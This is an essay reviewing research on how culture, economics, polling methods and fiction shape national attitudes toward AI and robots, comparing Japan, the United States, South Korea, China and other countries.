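Saying kind things about robots requires no sacrifice, so some researchers have tested how people treat machines when money is at stake. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play one of two games against either a person or an AI, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study.

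In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, so both get 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Players exchanged their points for small amounts of money.

| Choice | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
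| Second player shares | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |

Most American second players took advantage of an AI that had trusted them, though few did this to a person. Most Japanese second players shared with both people and AIs. Japanese players who took the money from an AI also felt guiltier than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7.

Japanese participants shared somewhat less often with the AI than with people, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap that small, so the results don't show that Japanese people treat the two exactly alike. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger, at least in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both players choose at the same time, the difference could have been due to chance.

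Karpus and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Japanese players may worry more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who loses out when the AI does, though the AI's points benefited nobody. *Philosophy*, LMU Munich's press release about the study, contrasts Japan with "the West" and quotes Karpus's conjecture that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before New York. Karpus and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, noting that behavior in these games may not carry over to the road.

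Another study, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), found less difference between the two countries. Both Japanese and American participants tended to treat machines as "them" rather than "us" and cooperated less with machines than with people. Giving the machine an on-screen face of the participant's own ethnicity could reduce this bias. Similarly, in an experiment in Egypt and Japan, Egyptians preferred a robot that spoke Arabic and the Japanese preferred one that spoke Japanese, so people may be bothered more by a machine's foreignness than by its being a machine.

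People in East Asia also differ in how they treat machines. Karpus and colleagues mention research in China in which people found it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than one with a human driver.

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared how Japanese and American participants judge robots in moral dilemmas. Castelo and Sarvary report that the Japanese participants in that study were more willing to judge robots morally and to let them intervene. But someone who thinks a robot can do right presumably also thinks it can deserve blame, which might take some of the blame off the company that built it.

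### Who made Japan a robot nation

Some critics think psychologists are trying to explain an image of Japan that Western writers partly invented. In the 1990s, the media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins wrote about "techno-orientalism", the Western habit of picturing Japan as a high-tech and slightly inhuman future. At a time when Western companies were losing business to Japanese ones, this unflattering stereotype portrayed the Japanese themselves as robotlike. The friendlier version of the stereotype still presents Japanese people as somehow closer to machines than everyone else.

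The writer Thomas Ramge sums up the stereotypes: Europeans see robots as enemies, Americans see them as servants, the Chinese as colleagues and the Japanese as friends. Emily Cross, who studies how people respond to robots, quotes him in Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* but adds that research might not support such strict divisions.

Japanese institutions also helped create the image. Ikari and colleagues discuss an argument by Selma Šabanović and others that Japan's identity as a "robot nation" may result from deliberate policy and communication. The government has long promoted social robots to help cope with an aging population, and companies have shown them at expositions and on television. If these efforts produced the attitude, people may have added Shinto as an explanation later.

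MacDorman and colleagues also suggest an economic reason for Japan's ease with robots. Japanese companies that brought in robots tended to retrain workers instead of dismissing them, so automation didn't look like a threat to jobs. This gave workers a good reason to like robots, whether or not they held animist beliefs. By 2000, Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States.

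Defenders of the religious theory can reasonably reply that although Western journalists may have exaggerated the difference, several large questionnaire studies have found one. Ikari and colleagues add that government promotion might explain why Japanese people care more about robots, but not why Americans who put humans first care less. They also suggest that religion may have influenced the promotion.

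But in their own data, personal religious belief plays only a small role. Stronger belief in the supernatural was associated with slightly less concern for robots among Americans and slightly more among the Japanese. This doesn't refute the theory, because a culture can influence people who don't share its religion. South Korea would be a good place to test it, because it has many Christians and many Buddhists who live under the same government and can watch the same television.

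If people's ease with machines comes from thousands of years of religious tradition, it should survive a few bad experiences with AI, but if it comes from advertising and secure jobs, it could disappear when companies start to replace workers.

### Liking a companion and trusting AI

Nearly all of this research measures whether people like machines, feel comfortable with them or care about them, not whether they think AI is safe.

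The Japanese players treated the AI better than the Americans did, but in the trust game they did not trust it more. The first player in that game has to decide whether to risk being let down by the AI, and almost the same share took that risk in Japan (79%) as in the United States (78%). Among second players, the Japanese were less likely than the Americans to predict that the AI would cooperate (70% against 83%).

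Seeing a mind in a machine could even make people more afraid of it, because something with a mind might have plans of its own. The tool specters of medieval Kyoto legend, for example, had souls and ate people. Anthropomorphism may also make people more vulnerable to harm without making them more worried, since a chatbot that seems like a friend can mislead its user more easily.

Researchers have rarely asked about loss of control in these comparisons. The closest measure is the social influence section of Bartneck and colleagues' questionnaire, which includes a statement about robots dominating society in the future. Japanese respondents averaged 2.63 on that section, Americans 2.32 and Germans 2.94, and the difference between the Japanese and the Americans was not statistically significant. These responses are about two decades old, from a time when the most advanced robot most respondents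 had encountered was a toy dog.

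## How far culture explains differences between countries in worry about AI

Experiments on robots and chatbots involve a few hundred people each, many of them students. National polls reach tens of thousands and show large differences between countries. But most polls measure general mood about AI rather than fear of a particular harm, and the results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is asked.

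### Excited, nervous, both or neither

The polling company Ipsos has run an annual survey, the AI Monitor, since 2022. Ipsos (2025) asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether products and services that use AI made them excited, made them nervous, and had more benefits than drawbacks. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report a Pew Research Center survey that asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

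| Country | Excited (Ipsos) | Nervous (Ipsos) | More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | More concerned than excited (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 43% | 85% | 32% |
| South Korea | 69% | 40% | 67% | 16% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 67% | 19% |
| Brazil | 57% | 46% | 58% | 48% |
| Japan | 46% | 29% | 48% | 28% |
| Australia | 40% | 67% | 47% | 49% |
| United States | 38% | 64% | 42% | 50% |

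Ipsos's 2025 report doesn't cover China, but the 2026 edition does. In its regional summary, 83% of respondents in China were excited about AI, compared with 79% in India, 76% in Indonesia, 74% in South Korea and 36% in Australia (Ipsos 2026). In China, 77% expected AI to improve the economy. In the same summary, an average of 29% were excited and 65% nervous in North America, while 56% were excited and 47% nervous in Latin America.

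These figures partly fit the idea that the West fears AI more. In 2025, the six most nervous countries were Australia, India, Canada, the United States, Ireland and Great Britain. But the same share of people were nervous in Poland as in South Korea (40%), and the shares in Germany (46%) and Italy (44%) were not much higher. The divide is between English-speaking countries and most others, rather than between West and East. Hollywood could be a reason, but English-speaking countries also share news and social media, and Poles have also watched Hollywood films such as *The Terminator*.

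Japan fits a cultural explanation less well. People in Japan were the least nervous about AI, but they were also less excited about it than people in half of the countries. We would expect more excitement if the Japanese loved machines. East Asian countries also differ widely. On excitement, Japan was 8 points away from the United States and 23 points away from South Korea, although Japan and South Korea share a long Buddhist and Confucian heritage.

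### Who answers the questions

Ipsos considers its samples in 17 of the 30 countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, representative of adults under 75. In 12 others, including Indonesia, Brazil and Singapore, respondents were more urban, more educated or richer than the general population. The Indian sample represents only part of the urban population.

All of the 13 countries with these narrower samples except Ireland were among the 13 most excited. The other country in the top 13 was South Korea, which had a general sample. Some of these countries would probably rank high anyway, but Ipsos's ranking can't show whether Indonesians in general share the views of well-off Indonesians with internet access.

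Pew interviewed people face to face in most of the poorer countries, using national samples, and its results look very different from Ipsos's. In Indonesia, 32% were mainly concerned about AI and 14% mainly excited, almost the same as in the Netherlands (34% and 16%). In Ipsos's survey, Indonesians were twice as likely as the Dutch to be excited.

Indian respondents were the second most nervous of any country's in Ipsos's survey but the second least concerned in Pew's. About a quarter of Pew's Indian respondents gave no answer, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Excluding those who didn't answer raises the share who were mainly concerned from 19% to about 26%, which is still low. In a third survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), only 22% of Indians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

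The questions differ too. Someone can tell Ipsos that they are both nervous and excited, while Pew asks them to weigh one feeling against the other. Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the share of people who told Ipsos they were nervous correlates only weakly (about 0.3) with the share who told Pew they were mainly concerned. Subtracting the share excited from the share nervous brings the Ipsos measure closer to Pew's question and raises the correlation to about 0.5. Anyone explaining why one country worries more than another should therefore first check that it does so in both surveys.

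Some differences pass this test. Americans, Australians and Canadians were more worried than the Japanese and South Koreans in both surveys. All five countries are rich, and Ipsos sampled the general population in each, so neither poverty nor unrepresentative samples can explain the gap.

### Changes too fast for a tradition

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, highlights India as the country with the sharpest rise in nervousness about AI. Nervousness there rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by two. Hindu ideas about gods and made beings didn't change over that year, so they can't explain the rise on their own.

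The rise may be smaller than it seems. Ipsos found that 58% of Indians were nervous in 2023, 51% in 2024, 65% in 2025 and 63% in 2026, so part of the jump in 2025 was a recovery from an unusually low figure. Excitement rose by 14 points between 2025 and 2026. Ipsos interviewed about four in five of its Indian respondents face to face in 2025, and even a modest change in how it reached people could produce swings this large.

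The United States changed just as quickly. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and was still 52% in 2026. Americans had known *The Terminator* for nearly forty years by 2023, so the film alone can't explain the timing of the rise, and at most it gave people a way to interpret the news.

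The order of countries has also changed. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analyzes an older Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted by phone between December 2019 and March 2020. The survey asked whether AI had been mostly good or mostly bad for society. Among those who chose one or the other, 84% of Indians and 78% of Japanese said good, but so did 74% of Swedes and 70% of Italians. Only 54% of Malaysians said good, about the same as in Germany and Britain.

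In 2025, Malaysia was the third most excited country about AI in Ipsos's survey and Sweden the third least. Half of Italians told Pew that they were mainly concerned, a share that only the United States matched. Some of the change since 2020 is due to different questions and samples, especially in Malaysia, where Ipsos's respondents were unusually well off. But a cultural explanation that fit the 2020 ranking would be hard to apply to the 2025 one.

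A cultural tradition could still explain a lasting difference between countries in worry about AI, even if it can't explain sudden changes. The low levels of worry in Japan and South Korea are the best candidates for this kind of explanation.

### Money, trust and jobs

Ipsos thinks the most compelling explanation for differences in enthusiasm about AI is economic, because the most excited countries tend to be those where people expect AI to help their economy. In its published percentages for the 30 countries, the share of people who expect AI to improve the economy correlates at about 0.8 with excitement but only about 0.1 with nervousness.

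Expecting AI to make the country richer is already a favorable opinion of AI, so it can hardly count as an independent cause of enthusiasm. South Korea is also a large exception to this link between economic expectations and enthusiasm. In 2025, only 29% of South Koreans expected AI to help the economy, almost the same share as in the United States (28%), but they were far more excited about AI than Americans were.

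National income is a more independent measure. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of eight countries in which people in the United States, Canada and Australia mostly expressed worry, while excitement was more common in India, Brazil and Nigeria. Within countries, the pattern reverses. Ipsos's 2026 survey found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous and the most positive. If wealth itself made people worry, rich people should be more nervous than their poorer neighbors. Economic growth may explain the difference instead, since people who have seen new technology arrive along with better jobs have good reason to welcome more of it.

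Across the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly also correlates with excitement about AI (at about 0.7) but not with nervousness. Americans and Japanese had similarly low trust in their governments (31% and 32%), but Americans were more than twice as likely to be nervous. South Koreans and Australians had identical levels of trust (46%) but felt very differently about AI.

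Pew's figures fit the trust explanation better. Where more people trust their own government to regulate AI, fewer tend to be mainly concerned about it (a correlation of about −0.5). Greece had the lowest trust, at 22%, and was among the most concerned countries, while India had the highest, at 89%, and was among the least concerned. Pew's question measures concern relative to excitement, so a country can score high because few people there are enthusiastic, even if few are very afraid.

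Trust in regulation may also result from people's views on AI, since someone who expects AI to go well has less reason to doubt the regulator. Half of the Greeks who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those mainly concerned.

In some countries, people are enthusiastic about AI but fear its effect on jobs. In 2026, 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI, but 55% expected it to make the job market worse and only 14% expected it to help. Judged only by the figures on jobs, South Korea would seem to be one of the most pessimistic countries in the world. General questions about AI can therefore be misleading, because people can like AI products and still dread what AI will do to employment.

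### Familiarity and age

People who have heard more about AI tend to be more excited about it. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But countries with greater awareness of AI are not consistently more excited about it. Awareness is strongly correlated with GDP per person (0.81), and Japan had the largest share of people who had heard a lot (53%), followed by France and Germany. In the United States, the share who had heard a lot rose from 26% to 47% between 2022 and 2025, and concern also rose.

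Using AI may matter more than being aware of it. Stanford HAI reports a survey of 47 countries in which more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. That survey was also online, and in Nigeria it reached mainly educated city dwellers. The researchers say the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. But Stanford HAI also notes that, across whole populations, people in richer countries use AI more. And in China, 79% told Ipsos in 2026 that they used AI tools even though they didn't always trust them.

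Age helps explain who worries about AI within a country, but it explains little of the difference between countries. Older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI in 18 of Pew's 25 countries, and in Greece the gap was 41 points. Ipsos found that the age of a country's population wasn't the main explanation for how nervous the country was. Japan has one of the oldest populations and was the least nervous country in the Ipsos survey.

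### Why Japan is lukewarm

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published in March 2026, starts from the opposite of the usual stereotype. It asks why the Japanese are so negative about AI when their government wants Japan to be the world's most AI-friendly country. It suggests three reasons:

- People are gloomy about the economy, and those who feel insecure tend to notice risks more than benefits.
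- They distrust government and business, the institutions promoting AI.
- Few of them use AI. About 19% of employees in Japan used it at work, compared with 30–55% in other countries with comparable data.

The foundation admits that low use could result from pessimism as well as cause it. Its article relies mostly on Ipsos data from 2024 and doesn't test the three explanations against each other.

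Rice and Wu's results support the point about trust. They measured trust in the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders on a four-point scale. In Japan, each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of a favorable view of AI by 2.8, more than in any of the other 19 economies. In India, South Korea and Taiwan, trust made no significant difference.

In Ipsos's 2025 survey, the most common Japanese answer on both the economy and health was that AI would make no difference, so "pessimism" isn't quite the right word. On the economy, 41% expected no change, 21% expected improvement and 21% expected harm. Americans were more likely to expect improvement (28%) or harm (33%). On health, 58% of Japanese respondents expected no difference. The foundation's three reasons can explain why the Japanese aren't enthusiastic, but not why so few are nervous, since a bad economy,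 distrust and unfamiliarity should all make people more worried.

Some of the difference between countries may come from how people answer surveys. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) notes that Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement across Ipsos's statements. Only 66% of Japanese respondents agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, the lowest share in any country, yet people in Japan probably don't care much less about disclosure than people elsewhere.

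However, a general reluctance to agree would lower excitement and nervousness by similar amounts, whereas Japan was 6 points below the international average on excitement and 24 points below it on nervousness. Most Japanese respondents (54%) disagreed that AI products made them nervous. So Japan does seem calmer than the English-speaking countries. Shinto, *Doraemon* or secure employment might help explain this, but the polls don't show which of them matters, if any does.

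### What 14% or 19% of the variance means

Rice and Wu made the most systematic attempt to compare explanations. They tested whether sex, age, education, religiousness, trust in institutions, support for science and exposure to science news predicted a favorable view of AI, and they also included which economy each person lived in. One model explained 14% of the variance in opinion, and another, designed for yes-or-no answers, explained roughly 19%.

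The remaining 81–86% is disagreement among people who live in the same place, because the models already include a separate term for each economy. That term captures everything its residents have in common on average, including a shared culture. Some of the disagreement comes from personality, work and experience, and some from the crude measure, a single question with two answers. Differences in family or regional tradition could also contribute, but they wouldn't explain why people in one country worry more than people in another.

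Culture can explain at most the 5–7% of the variation that was between economies. That share also reflects growth, government policy, news coverage, the wording of each translation and everything else that differs between economies such as France and Taiwan.

On the other hand, 5–7% of the variance can reflect a large gap between countries. Suppose that half of a sample lives in countries where 55% think AI is good for society, and the other half in countries where 78% do. These are about the averages of the two groups into which Rice and Wu sorted most of the economies. Overall, 66.5% have a favorable view, so the total variance is 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.223. Each group is 11.5 points from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.115² = 0.013, or about 6% of the total. The 23-point gap accounts for so little of the variance because people within each group disagree so much.

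Rice and Wu's control variables could also hide some of culture's influence. If a culture teaches people to trust institutions, and that trust makes them favorable to AI, the influence appears in the model as an effect of trust rather than culture. To find out how much of the difference between countries is cultural, researchers would have to measure the beliefs or stories themselves, as psychologists have tried to do with animism.

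A few researchers have tried to explain these differences with general measures of culture. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 20 countries that included Geert Hofstede's scores, which rate national cultures on traits such as individualism. In that study, age, sex and education explained most of the variation in people's views of AI. But Hofstede's scores are broad and don't cover what people believe about machines or which stories they know, so the result is stronger evidence against using these scores than against culture as an explanation.

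### A small comparison of Germany and China

Brauner and colleagues also surveyed 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade. They rated how likely each one was, how risky, how beneficial, and how good or bad overall.

As the researchers expected, German participants were more cautious and Chinese participants more optimistic. In their overall judgments, Chinese participants gave risk and benefit almost equal weight (−0.46 and 0.48), while Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk (0.72 and −0.34). So the Chinese participants' optimism doesn't seem to have come from ignoring risk.

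The study is too small to show much about either country. Each participant rated 15 statements, so only about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese rated each one. Both groups were convenience samples, and the researchers chose the two countries because they had easy access to participants there. They mention China's collectivist culture, state-led AI strategy and favorable media coverage as possible causes of optimism, but a comparison of two countries can't separate these.

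A 2022 comparison by Sindermann and colleagues found that Chinese participants accepted AI more than Germans did but didn't fear it less. This matches Ipsos's data, in which the factors associated with enthusiasm are only weakly associated with nervousness.

### Polls on control and regulation

These rankings come from questions about products, services and daily life, not about whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. There is very little good polling on those fears outside the West. The survey of students in Jammu included a question about AI surpassing human control, but its answer scale was too confusing to interpret. The nine-country survey on military AI, which included China, counted threats to humanity's existence together with job losses and other risks.

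A survey of 21 countries by Ipsos and Google, reported by Stanford HAI, asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to use regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Most respondents in India (54%), South Africa (53%) and Ireland (52%) chose regulation. The share was 44% in the United States, 33% in Japan, 30% in South Korea and 29% in Nigeria. The countries that leaned most toward regulation were on three continents, and India and Japan, two of the largest Asian democracies, differed by 21 percentage points.

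But this question is about protecting industries, and people who worry about losing control of AI want regulation for other reasons. Nearly 70% of respondents wanted AI development to be regulated in a 2023 poll by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, cited by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. Someone who wants safety rules for chatbots but sees no need to protect older industries from chatbots could give the majority answer in both polls.

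## How fiction reaches officials, engineers and executives

Polls describe what millions of people think about AI, but a few thousand officials, engineers and executives make most of the decisions. A story could therefore matter a great deal without moving public opinion, if it reached the right people. Writers who believe this has happened usually mention a minister who quoted a film or an engineer who loved a comic. Such examples differ in what they show, and it helps to grade them:

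- **Decoration.** Someone uses a story to name, explain or sell a thing they would have done anyway. A speech or a product name is enough to show this.
- **Motive.** A story draws someone into a career or a project. The evidence is usually the person's own word, and it is stronger if similar people who didn't know the story made different choices.
- **Cause.** Without the story, a decision would have gone differently. Showing this takes drafts, minutes or witnesses.

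The best-known case in which fiction may have influenced policy is American. In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could really happen. The general looked into it and replied that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Specialists had worried about this for years, so the film may only have sped up the directive, but the link from the film to Reagan's question to the directive can be traced.

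Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI in 2023, a few months before he signed an executive order on AI. An aide who watched it with him said that it gave him more to worry about, but also suggested that he was already worried. The film was closer to an illustration of his concern than a cause of it, and the same is true of the fiction in most of the cases from outside the West.

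### The Inobe family

In 2007, the Japanese government published a piece of fiction about robots as part of Innovation 25, a long-term plan Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had requested to describe Japan in 2025 and how to get there. The council's chair admits in Kurokawa's *Interim report of "Innovation 25"* that the result was unusual for its kind. It began with a message from the innovation minister, Sanae Takaichi, followed by a day in the life of an imaginary family, the Inobes, whose name is short for the Japanese word for "innovation".

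In *Looking Ahead by Going Back* (2018), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson criticizes the story of the Inobes, a married couple who live with their children and one set of grandparents. A humanoid housekeeper and other robots do the chores and help look after the children and grandparents, so the wife can stay at home and perhaps work from there. Robertson argues that the plan assumes women will be more willing to marry, have more children and live with their in-laws if they have robots to help. She thinks "renovation" describes this better than "innovation", because the government was using new machines to restore an old kind of household.

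The Japanese government gave different reasons for wanting robots. Its final plan, *Long-term Strategic Guidelines "Innovation 25"* (2007), starts from a shrinking population. The government expected the working-age population to fall by as many as 13.5 million by 2025, leaving two working-age people for every person over 65, down from 3.3 in 2005. It also warned that Japan's share of the world economy could shrink from 15% to 4% by 2025 if the country didn't stay competitive. Under the plan, robots would reduce the burden on caregivers, cut the time people spend on housework and take over dangerous jobs.

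The plan also lists the sources the government used for its picture of 2025: 385 responses from the public, about 2,200 proposals from members of Japan's Science Council, and a forecasting survey of some 2,500 experts. The list includes no novels, comics or films. Many of those experts had presumably grown up with Astro Boy, and he may have affected what they thought possible, but nobody asked them about his influence.

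The story of the Inobes is therefore an odd kind of decoration, because officials wrote it themselves to promote their policy. In the English summary by the Innovation 25 Strategy Council (2007), Takaichi insists that the plan is not a mere "dream". Robertson's criticism doesn't depend on the story having influenced anything, because the story shows what the planners took for granted about families more clearly than their policy tables do.

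Takaichi is now prime minister, and in July 2026 she chaired the government's main council on science and innovation (Cabinet Office minutes, 2026). Her government's *AI Robotics Strategy*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, aims for more than 30% of the world market and cites labor shortages and economic security as reasons. An accompanying policy package sets a goal of about 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040. The first jobs it lists for them are inspection, carrying goods, cleaning, loading and welding.

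Experts on Japanese policy still mention fiction. In an interview for CSIS, *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, Habuka begins with aging and labor shortages, then adds that Japan has a robot-friendly culture, familiar from animation and comics. But when the government proposed an AI law in 2025, the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill gave two reasons for it: public unease about AI, and Japan's lag in AI investment and use. The outline cites a survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, compared with 67% of Americans. Only 13% of the Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe.

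Concern about controlling AI reached the law's supporters in technical language. In a resolution, Japan's House of Councillors, the upper house of parliament, asked the government to promote research on "AI alignment", AI researchers' term for making AI act in line with human ethics and aims. The ruling party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, when discussing the future of AI.

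### Engineers who grew up with Astro Boy

Engineers are more likely than officials to say that a story changed their lives. Tomotaka Takahashi, who designed the small talking robot that Japan sent to the International Space Station in 2013, has often said that he wanted to build robots because he read *Astro Boy* as a child. When Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, launched the robot Pepper in 2014, he recalled being bothered as a boy that Astro Boy had no heart. He wanted a robot that could respond to people's feelings. Gray found that such memories are common in Japanese robotics.

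Even if the speakers remember their motives correctly, their accounts are weak evidence that Japan has more roboticists because of Astro Boy. If 80% of a generation of Japanese children read the comics or watched the series (an invented figure), then about 80% of that generation's roboticists would have done so even if Astro Boy had no effect on anyone's career. To show that it did, researchers would need evidence that roboticists, before choosing their careers, were keener on him than other children who were equally good at mathematics. Son was also selling a product, and his childhood memory was good publicity for it.

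A motive drawn from fiction doesn't guarantee a successful product either. A French company that SoftBank had bought did much of the work on Pepper, and SoftBank stopped making the robot in 2020 after about 27,000 units. In 2003, the neuroscientist Mitsuo Kawato proposed an "Atom Project", named after Astro Boy, who is called Atom in Japanese. It would have spent 50 billion yen a year for 30 years to build a robot with the abilities of a five-year-old child. It never got the money, even though almost every official who could have approved it knew the character. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese companies were the stars of a robotics summit in Tokyo in May 2026. They had adapted technology from Japan and the United States, often to mass-produce it more cheaply.

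Engineers also draw on fiction from other countries. Osawa and colleagues describe two Japanese researchers who say they were influenced by cyberpunk, the science fiction of the 1980s and after about computer networks and altered bodies. Masahiko Inami connects his work on making objects look transparent with the camouflage in the Japanese series *Ghost in the Shell*. Jun Rekimoto named a system for seeing through another person's eyes after a phrase in *Neuromancer*, by the American-Canadian writer William Gibson. Palmer Luckey, the American founder of the virtual reality company Oculus, lists the Japanese novels *Sword Art Online* among his influences. Fiction may have influenced what Inami built, since his invention does something like what the fictional camouflage does, but the name of Rekimoto's system is not enough to show that fiction influenced its design.

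The most systematic study of what AI researchers read comes from Britain. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, describes interviews with 20 AI researchers. She and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard found that literature played six roles in their field:

- influencing the focus of research
- attracting people to the career
- holding the community together
- helping researchers explain their work
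- prompting ethical thought
- offering models of future societies

One researcher had wanted to become a real-life Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in Isaac Asimov's stories. Another said that *Neuromancer* had made his team want a cooler interface, though it wasn't the source of the team's ideas.

Dillon writes that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be wrong or exaggerated. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a magazine, not in a story, as people say. A better example of direct influence is one of Clarke's novels, about a space elevator, which inspired the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying, unsuccessfully, to design a pulley for one.

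*What AI researchers read* is a pilot study of 20 researchers, all of whom worked in the United Kingdom. The works they mentioned were mainly by white British and American men. At one leading research center, two common rooms are named after Asimov and the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher took this as a hint that she should read them. A similar study in Seoul or Bangalore might find different books, but it might also find the same ones because researchers everywhere read papers in English and use terms that came from English-language fiction.

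Larger surveys are possible. In *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, Stanway (2022) noticed that astronomers had many anecdotes about science fiction and careers but no good statistics, so she ran two surveys of British astronomers. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI researchers in Asia or Africa. Even a large survey of a profession, though, leaves out people who loved the same books but chose other careers.

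### Rules with a fictional ancestor

Fiction is most likely to influence rules when people are writing them for machines that don't exist yet. Few lawyers had worked on that problem, but Asimov had been writing about it since 1942.

In March 2007, South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it was preparing a Robot Ethics Charter. The small drafting team included futurists and a science fiction writer. Osawa and colleagues count the charter among attempts to base real codes on Asimov's Three Laws. Under the draft, a robot should obey people as a friend, helper and partner, and should not hurt them, which is similar to Asimov's first two laws. Other articles are less like Asimov's laws and deal with the duties of manufacturers and users, including the protection of personal information.

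A 2008 law on the development of intelligent robots allowed but did not require the government to issue an ethics charter, and the government did not put the 2007 draft into force. South Korea's main AI law, which took effect in January 2026, sets duties for companies rather than rules for machines. Companies must, for example, tell users when they are dealing with AI and manage the risks of systems used in areas like health care.

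So Asimov probably influenced the draft's wording, but the wording had little effect on robots. The choice of Asimov also counts against the idea that countries regulate according to their own stories. Korean children had a famous robot of their own in the animated film *Robot Taekwon V* (1976), yet the drafters turned to an American writer. Similarly, Chiba University in Japan referred to Asimov's laws in a charter for its robot researchers, although Osamu Tezuka had written a longer set in Japanese.

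Osawa and colleagues report that two novelists in Japan, Satoshi Hase and Taiyo Fujii, have served on the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's main association of AI researchers, and were involved in creating its ethical standards. The association adopted its guidelines in 2017. Eight of the nine articles cover how researchers should behave, for example by respecting privacy and being fair. The ninth requires an AI to follow the same guidelines as the association's members if it is to become a member of society, or something close to one.

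That article sounds like science fiction, and the novelists on the committee may have influenced it. Most of the cases here lack even that possible link. But AI researchers could also have thought of the article's idea themselves. Only the committee's drafts, or its members' memories, could show who proposed the article and whether anyone had a story in mind. The guidelines are also a professional code, so even a proven influence on them would not be an influence on Japanese law.

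### Why China promotes science fiction

The Chinese government has supported science fiction more openly than any other. In August 2020, the China Film Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology issued guidelines to encourage science fiction films. They called for better scripts, visual effects and scientific advice, and for films that express Chinese values and encourage innovation. In 2021, the government promised to support the science fiction industry as part of a national plan for scientific literacy. Chengdu hosted the World Science Fiction Convention in 2023.

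Chinese officials may have come to approve of science fiction partly because they thought it influences the careers people choose. The British writer Neil Gaiman has often said that he asked an official at a 2007 convention in Chengdu why the authorities had changed their view. The official said that China was good at making other people's inventions but not at inventing, so it had sent a delegation to Apple, Microsoft and Google, where many of the people turned out to have read science fiction when they were young. The story depends on Gaiman's memory of one conversation. If the story is accurate, officials acted on a belief that fiction motivates people, and their evidence was no better than the anecdotes about Astro Boy.

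China's history suggests that the state can pursue technology without help from fiction. In 1983, during a campaign against "spiritual pollution", officials attacked science fiction, and most of the magazines that published it closed. Three years later, the government began its 863 Program, a large research effort that included intelligent computers and robots. Nummi (2022), in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, traces official enthusiasm for technology to the leadership's wish to catch up with industrial powers. She also repeats two government insiders' account that China's "Sputnik moment" in AI was the March 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. Sixteen months after that match, the government published its plan to lead the world in AI.

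Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, is the Chinese writer with the best access to people who build AI. In 2022, SenseTime, a company known for facial recognition, made him the head of a new center for science fiction research. Internet executives had already adopted his vocabulary. In the last book of his trilogy, aliens destroy the solar system by collapsing it into two dimensions, and Chinese businesspeople now speak of a "dimensionality reduction strike" when a company with better technology wipes out an older industry. They would have competed just as hard without the phrase. Liu's appointment may have made no practical difference either, as there is no public sign that he changed any of SenseTime's products.

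Nummi quotes Liu Cixin comparing China in 2014 to the United States in the golden age of science fiction, with a future "full of threats and challenges". Readers who took their view of advanced intelligence from Liu's *The Three-Body Problem* would expect such an intelligence to kill them as a precaution.

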